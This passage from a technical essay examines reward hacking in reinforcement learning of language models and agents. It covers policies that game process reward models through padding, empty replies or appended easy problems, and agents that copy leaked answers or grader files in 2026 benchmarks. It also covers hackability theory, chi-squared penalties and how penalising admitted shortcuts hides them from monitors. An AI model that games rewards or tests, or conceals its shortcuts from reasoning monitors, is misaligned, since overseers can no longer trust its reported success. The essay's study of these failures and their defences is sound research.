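Using the minimum removes the reward for padding but doesn't reward solving the problem. A correct proof whose steps all score 0.8 has a minimum of 0.8, and so does a single harmless remark that scores 0.8. The proof is riskier because each additional step could score low and bring down the minimum. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on step rewards alone, it eventually learned to give such remarks. After about 270 updates, its step rewards were rising while its accuracy fell sharply, and it had begun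 to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its scores for these replies could not take into account that no solution would follow.

A verifiable reward breaks the tie. If a correct final answer adds 1, the proof's reward rises to 1.8 and the remark's stays at 0.8. Cheng and colleagues had known answers for only about 800 of their 8,000 problems, but these were enough to keep training stable.

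### Gaming the number of steps

Using an average instead of a sum also invites trouble. Rahman and colleagues tried this reward:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the reward model accepts the answer, otherwise 0)

Suppose a wrong answer has five steps, three of them correct. Its reward is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding 15 trivial correct steps makes 18 of 20 steps correct and raises the reward to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, although the answer is still wrong.

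The policy in Rahman and colleagues' experiment learned to do this. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between the 80th and 270th updates, as it split simple additions into several parts. This reward formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

Another formula gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps. Adding steps no longer raises the total, since five correct steps earn 0.2 each and a single correct step earns 1. But the training method also subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.3, the five-step solution ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the one-step solution with 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse when they subtracted an average for each step, and avoided it by subtracting an average for each token instead.

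The third failure occurred without step credit, when the only reward was the reward model's score for the whole answer. The policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model gave full marks based on the appended problem, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. This took only 50 to 100 updates with the reward models that checked solutions step by step. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

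In all three failures, the policy exploits the form of the answer, which the people who wrote the reward formulas had taken for granted. Rahman and colleagues' reward models had learned mostly from solutions in which each step contained one idea and each response addressed one problem. As with the robot and its bell, training then pushed the policy toward answers where this no longer held.

### Testing process reward models

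Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, put two families of public process reward models through increasingly demanding tests. They first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution or changing its length should barely affect its score, and most scores shifted by less than 0.1. But the models missed many errors that the researchers introduced, and the two families missed different kinds.

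Next, the researchers used an optimiser to search for extra text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, this text tripled the average score from the smallest reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It had little effect on the two 7-billion-parameter models.

In the last test, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with one of the reward models as the only source of reward. When they used the smallest reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the language model never solved more than 4% of the problems.

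To find out what the policy had learned, they reworded its answers without changing the mathematics:

| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't have come from correct solutions either, because accuracy stayed so low.

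Rewording had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the first test. But that test used only the two larger reward models, so it doesn't show whether the smallest one already gave certain styles higher scores in ordinary solutions.

The second reward model in the training test is designed to find the first error, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole answer. In fewer than 100 updates, the policy was writing the same opening sentence for every problem, saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopping. Its reward was 1.0 and its accuracy was 0%. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in using the minimum.

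These tests show that a high step reward is no evidence of progress, but they don't show that outcome-only training would have done better. They used one small policy on problems that were much too hard for it, and a policy that almost never succeeds would have learned little from outcome scores either.

### Reweighting credit without changing its total

Several methods from 2026 start from the advantage that GRPO gives a whole run based on its outcome, and use information about the steps only to decide how to divide that advantage among them.

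*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) calls its version TASPO. The agent attempts the same task eight times. A second language model reads the successful attempts, extracts advice from them, and checks which advice applies to each of the other attempts. The agent's model then rereads each attempt with and without the advice. If the advice raises an action's probability more than it raises the probabilities of the other actions in the attempt, that action gets a larger share of the credit if the attempt succeeded and a smaller share of the blame if it failed.

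The weights are positive and average 1 over the turns of a run. Suppose a successful run has an advantage of 0.75, and its three turns have weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The turns get advantages of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, which still average 0.75.

This rules out the failures caused by adding up step rewards. No action in a failed run can get positive credit, so twenty idle turns can't get more credit than a correct solution. Adding turns to a successful run doesn't increase its total credit either, because the method averages over turns.

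However, it doesn't ensure that the credit goes to the right actions. Suppose an agent sometimes rereads its instructions, which makes no difference to the outcome, so it does this equally often in successful and failed runs. If the advantages are 1 for success and −1 for failure, uniform credit for rereading averages to zero. But if the advice happens to favour rereading, the weight might be 1.2 in successful runs and 0.8 in failed ones. The average credit is then (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2, so training makes rereading more common. Keeping the weights close to 1 limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

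Yang and colleagues themselves point out that the guarantee covers only the size and sign of the credit, and that the direction of the policy update can still change. RUDDER's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent that maximises the sum of its redistributed rewards, whereas here each action gets only its own share. The same is true of RREDCoT, even when its weights add up to 1.

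On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, TASPO raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from about 75% to 86–88%. These numbers are approximate because the preprint leaves two important settings blank and gives slightly different figures in different tables. Training the model to imitate its own advised behaviour, without using the outcomes, gave a success rate of only 28%.

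*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole runs instead of steps. Coding agents normally get equal credit for every run that passes the tests, even if the run leaves the surrounding program messy. Here, a grading agent compares all the attempts at a task and gives each passing run a quality factor of at most 1. The method multiplies each passing run's advantage by its factor, then scales all these advantages up to restore their original total.

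If 3 of 12 runs pass, each passing run has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing run has −0.25, so the totals are 2.25 and −2.25. Multiplying the passing runs' advantages by quality factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4 reduces them to 0.75, 0.64 and 0.3, and the penalties then exceed the rewards by 0.56. Rescaling raises the three advantages to 1, 0.85 and 0.4, which brings their total back to 2.25.

Rescaling to restore the total slowed the growth in run length and raised the pass rate. Over the first 30 updates, the average run grew from 47,000 tokens to 70,000 with rescaling and to 114,000 without it. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the pass rate after 28 updates was 62.2% with rescaling and 56.2% without it. Training on test results alone gave 50.2%, after a sharp decline in the preceding updates.

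Dividing a run's credit among its steps without changing the total can't correct a wrong outcome score. A run that passes the tests by copying a leaked solution starts with the same positive advantage as one that passes without copying. Dong and colleagues therefore had the grader look for such runs and set their scores to zero before dividing the credit.

### When step rewards are worth using

The main argument for step rewards is that they speed up training. With them, Cheng and colleagues' model reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in about 30% of the updates it needed with verifiable rewards alone. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the reward model and the work of collecting the 800,000 human judgements used to train it.

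The evidence for better final results is weaker. In the same study, step rewards alone scored 1 point higher than verifiable rewards with the main starting model, 1.8 points higher with another, and 0.3 points lower with the third. A published PRIME model built from the main starting model averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.3% for verifiable rewards, but its training differed in other ways. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and trained on outcomes instead.

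Rahman and colleagues report more favourable results, but their method did not reward steps individually. Their best reward model led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. Step-by-step checking improved the model's verdict on the whole answer, and the policy received that single verdict as its reward, applied equally to every token.

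They also compared three kinds of reward model on three of the benchmarks. A model that gave only a verdict led to 33.5% accuracy, and one that marked each step before its verdict led to 34.0%. One that also wrote out its reasoning about each step led to 41.1%, so the written reasoning evidently mattered much more than the marks.

Step credit raised accuracy in one case, from 41.1% to 44.0%. With the best of these reward models, Rahman and colleagues credited only the correct steps in accepted answers and blamed only the incorrect steps in rejected ones. However, without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led to step inflation, because the reward model missed most errors in very long solutions.

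These modest gains are consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome scores are statistically almost as good as step rewards if the data covers enough behaviour. Step rewards should matter most when coverage is poor. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, each has an advantage of zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. TASPO can't help either, because it has no successful attempts to draw on. A process reward model can still distinguish a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one.

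But on these same problems, outcome scores can't reveal a bad step reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy in this situation, and it learned to sound convincing. It is safer to mix in problems that have known answers and that the model sometimes solves, as Cheng and colleagues did for a tenth of their problems, and to stop training when the step rewards rise but accuracy on those problems does not.

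## When the episode score itself measures the wrong thing

Checking step rewards against episode scores is a good safeguard only if the scores measure what the designers want, because a learned reward that reproduces the scores perfectly also reproduces their faults.

Suppose the dispatcher wants each parcel to reach its owner, but counts every parcel the robot hands over to anybody. In one shift, the robot can take six parcels to their owners or leave twelve with the receptionist:

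| Shift | Parcels that reach their owners | Score | Learned return at 1 point per hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to door | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reception only | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The learned reward fits both scores exactly, and it leads the robot to the reception desk. Retraining stopped the robot from ringing its bell because the new scores differed from the reward model's predictions. Here the new scores match the predictions, so retraining on more reception shifts won't correct the reward. RUDDER's closing correction doesn't help either, because it only makes the per-step rewards add up to the score. To find the fault, the dispatcher needs information from outside the scores, such as a complaint from somebody still waiting for a parcel.

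### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for the true one. As Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π′ to π then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

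One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing. It earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

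Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy reward is almost never safe. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same is true if the agent can choose only policies that are close to the best on the proxy.

The proof is simple for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and then follow one of two policies for the whole episode. Suppose the two rewards are not hackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. The agent can mix them by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same true return as one of these mixtures and the same proxy return as one of them, possibly a different one. If the true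 return matched at λ = 0.4 and the proxy return at λ = 0.6, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would have a higher true return than the policy but a lower proxy return, so the rewards would be hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof for agents that instead randomize their actions at each step. It shows that some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, unless the same small changes always raise both.

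Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that differs from the true ranking. The 2026 paper corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which holds only if the policies differ in more than one way. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally, and an equal ranking gives the agent no guidance.

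If the agent doesn't discount, step rewards that always add up to the episode score are strictly return-equivalent to it, meaning every episode has the same return under both. The step rewards are therefore hackable exactly when the score is.

However, almost every score fails this definition, so it can't separate good scores from bad ones. It also counts harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but nobody needs to worry that training will lead there. A score is hackable if some change would raise it while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change.

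### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when training does find it. They distinguish three ways in which a proxy can go wrong:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. The dispatcher might deduct too little for a rescue.
- *Ontological misspecification*: the proxy uses the wrong concept, such as counting hand-overs instead of parcels that reach their owners.
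- *Wrong scope*: the proxy measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. The dispatcher might record delays only on the ground floor.

They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and trained policy networks of increasing size on each:

| Task | Kind of fault | Proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
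| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Weights | Gives health too little weight | No |
| Epidemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
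| Riverraid (Atari) | Concept | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Concept | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

In one traffic task, the policy controls a car merging onto a busy highway, and the score is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose nine highway cars travel at 25 metres per second while a tenth merges at 20, for an average of 24.5. If the tenth car stops on the ramp and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 27, even though the tenth car never joins the highway.

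The sudden drops matter because the results for smaller networks gave little warning of them. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, so a strong correlation did not guarantee safety.

The "no" entries refer only to network size, so they don't rule out problems from longer training. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy with the wrong weights, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

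In the glucose task, whether a reward misstates the goal also depends on which reward researchers call the true one. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who can't afford much insulin, so they treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. A later study with the same kind of simulator treated health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Analyzing the scores could not settle which choice is right.

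### What step rewards hide and reveal

Splitting the score into step rewards can't remove its faults, but it might change how easy they are to notice.

Learning a per-step reward can make errors in the episode score harder to notice. Anybody can read the dispatcher's rule, "count every hand-over", and ask who receives the parcels, but nobody can read a neural network with tens of thousands of parameters that way. If the robot's log doesn't record who took each parcel, the network can't give the two kinds of hand-over different rewards.

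Some faults in the episode score can't be traced to a particular step. In the highway example, each step's reward is the average speed of the cars. That reward looks sensible at every step, and it is slightly higher than usual while the car waits on the ramp. Splitting the reward by car would reveal more than splitting it by time, because the waiting car would earn nothing for the whole episode.

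Step rewards are most useful when the agent exploits the score through a single event. Suppose a coding agent works for 100 steps and scores 1 if its program passes the tests. It normally succeeds 10% of the time, but at step 40 it can open a file with the expected answers, which guarantees a pass. The reward for opening the file depends on how the method divides the score:

| Method | Reward for opening the file |
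|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.01 |
| Changes in predicted score, while the agent rarely cheats | 0.90 |
| Changes in predicted score, once it cheats in 95% of runs | about 0.05 |

Dividing the episode score equally gives the step where the agent cheats the same reward as the other 99 steps, so the cheat is hard to spot. A penalty on uneven rewards, as in randomized return decomposition, would also shrink that step's reward. RUDDER bases each step's reward on the change in the predicted score, so the cheating step gets a high reward. A person who looked up the step with the highest reward would find the agent reading the answers.

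But this warning sign fades as the cheating becomes routine. Once the agent cheats in nearly every run, the predictor's estimate of success is high from the first step, and opening the file hardly changes it. Designers would therefore have to inspect the step rewards throughout training, or keep an old predictor for comparison.

Even a reward of 0.90 doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a legitimate breakthrough at step 40 could receive the same reward. A reviewer can use the step rewards to decide which steps to inspect, but has to know what the episode score was meant to measure to judge whether those steps are a problem.

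### Shortcuts in current agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often language-model agents take such shortcuts. They test finished models rather than methods for dividing credit among steps, but they show how large the gap between score and goal can be.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents a data set and asked them to improve a prediction program's score on a public test. A hidden test then measured whether the improvement was real. In one task, each row of data belongs to a source, such as a user, and every source has its own fixed offset:

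target = part predictable from the features + offset of the source + noise

The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the offsets instead of predicting anything. The hidden test has new sources, so this lookup no longer works.

Across seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 in runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 in other runs.

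In half of the runs, it is debatable whether this counts as hacking, because the agent's instructions were to optimise the public score, and looking up a source's offset in the training data did that. In the other half, the prompt included a warning against leakage and overlapping sources, yet the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the clear hacking runs showed signs that the agent had recognised the problem.

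*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates on a different set of tasks, from 0% to 13.9% across 13 mostly older models. In one task, the agent had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead used two calls to find a file left over from the grading system and copy the answers.

Reinforcement learning may encourage these shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning. It took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

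Models also took shortcuts more often on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on the standard tasks but took them in 1.8% of runs on harder versions. An increase in one model could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13. Shortcuts also became much more common in chains of five tasks, where the agent first had to produce something it couldn't check itself.

The most effective fix was to repair the scoring. Thaman hid the grader's files, verified each step and made the format checks stricter. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This works for the loopholes that designers know about.

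### A penalty in the wrong place

Reviewers can also read what a model writes while it works. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, often on grounds of efficiency. Penalising such passages during training is tempting.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If training penalises the mentions, the model could learn to take the same 100 shortcuts and mention only 20. Mentioned shortcuts would fall by 75%, while unmentioned ones would rise from 20 to 80.

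In Pan and colleagues' terms, such a penalty uses the wrong concept, because it measures mentions of shortcuts rather than their use. It is also an error of credit assignment. To discourage the shortcut, the penalty would have to fall on the step where the model takes it, but it falls on the step where the model admits to it and so discourages the admission. Anyone who judged the training by the penalty alone would see a large improvement, even if the model still took shortcuts.

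Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) says the company avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. The same caution applies to learned step rewards. If designers use these rewards to look for faults but also train the reward model to remove suspicious peaks, the peaks will disappear even if the faults remain.

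### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another defence is to assume that the score has unknown faults and limit how much the agent can exploit them. It starts from a *trusted policy*, one whose behaviour people already find acceptable. Pan and colleagues compared new policies with a trusted one and flagged those whose actions differed too much. Each version of this detector did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

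Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the comparison into training. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the steps the trusted policy takes. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This is more lenient than Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a mediocre policy doesn't count as hacking if it does at least as well as the trusted one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in this sense.

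Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Each gain is the new policy's average reward per step minus the trusted policy's, with later steps discounted. The unit is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

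χ² = average of (new frequency / trusted frequency − 1) over the new policy's steps

A frequency here is the share of time a policy spends taking a particular action in a particular state.

The limit follows from splitting the proxy into two parts:

1. Rescale both rewards so that, under the trusted policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the trusted policy, the remainder averages 0 and has a variance of 1 − r².
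3. Under the new policy, the proxy gain is r times the true gain plus the new average of the remainder.
4. That average can differ from 0 only because the new policy visits steps with different frequencies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
5. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the limit.

Suppose r is 0.8, and the new policy spends 50% of its time on one group of steps, up from 10%, without changing the proportions within the group or among the other steps. Then χ² is about 1.78, and √((1 − r²)χ²) is about 0.8. If the proxy gain is 1.2, the true gain is at least (1.2 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.5. If the proxy gain is 0.6, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse.

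If the trusted policy took those steps only 0.01% of the time, the square root would rise to about 30, and the proxy would have to improve by more than 30 standard deviations before the result guaranteed anything. If the trusted policy never took them, χ² would be infinite. A robot that suddenly starts leaving every parcel at reception therefore receives a large penalty, even though nothing in the score indicates a problem.

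In training, the agent maximises its proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². Language-model training commonly uses a similar penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions and grows much more slowly. If an action becomes 100 times as likely, its KL term is about 4.6, while its χ² term is about 100.

Comparing two policies only by their actions can miss a gradual drift. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the trusted policy looked similar in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often the policies visit each state detects this drift. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that act over many turns.

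The experiments used five tasks, with five runs per method. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
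| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the trusted one. With the χ² penalty, every policy ended up better.

### What the protection costs

The main drawback is that the penalty discourages good changes from the trusted policy as much as bad ones. The χ² policy achieved 86% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the epidemic task, presumably because the best epidemic policies behave very differently from the trusted one. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, and if the trusted policy never does something essential, the agent can't learn it.

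The penalty must also have the right strength. The theorem suggests a value that depends on r, but calculating r requires true rewards for a sample of steps. The table shows each method at its best setting, and finding that setting also required the true reward. A designer who has only the faulty score would have to guess the strength.

Estimating χ² requires another neural network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Its output becomes part of the reward, so the policy may learn to exploit that network too, as happened when Tien and colleagues penalised unfamiliar behaviour in a similar way.

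The theorem compares rewards step by step, which creates a further difficulty for rewards learned from episode scores. In the earlier example of potential shaping, a reward for loading parcels gave the same total for every shift as the true reward for delivering them. But if the trusted robot loads and delivers six parcels in a 200-step shift, the two rewards never fall on the same step. Their correlation is about −0.03, so the reward for loading doesn't qualify as a correlated proxy.

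Treating each whole episode as a single action would solve this, because the correlation would then depend only on the totals. But χ² would compare the probabilities of entire trajectories, which can differ by enormous factors after 200 steps even when the policies differ only slightly at each step. The penalty would rule out almost any change to the policy.
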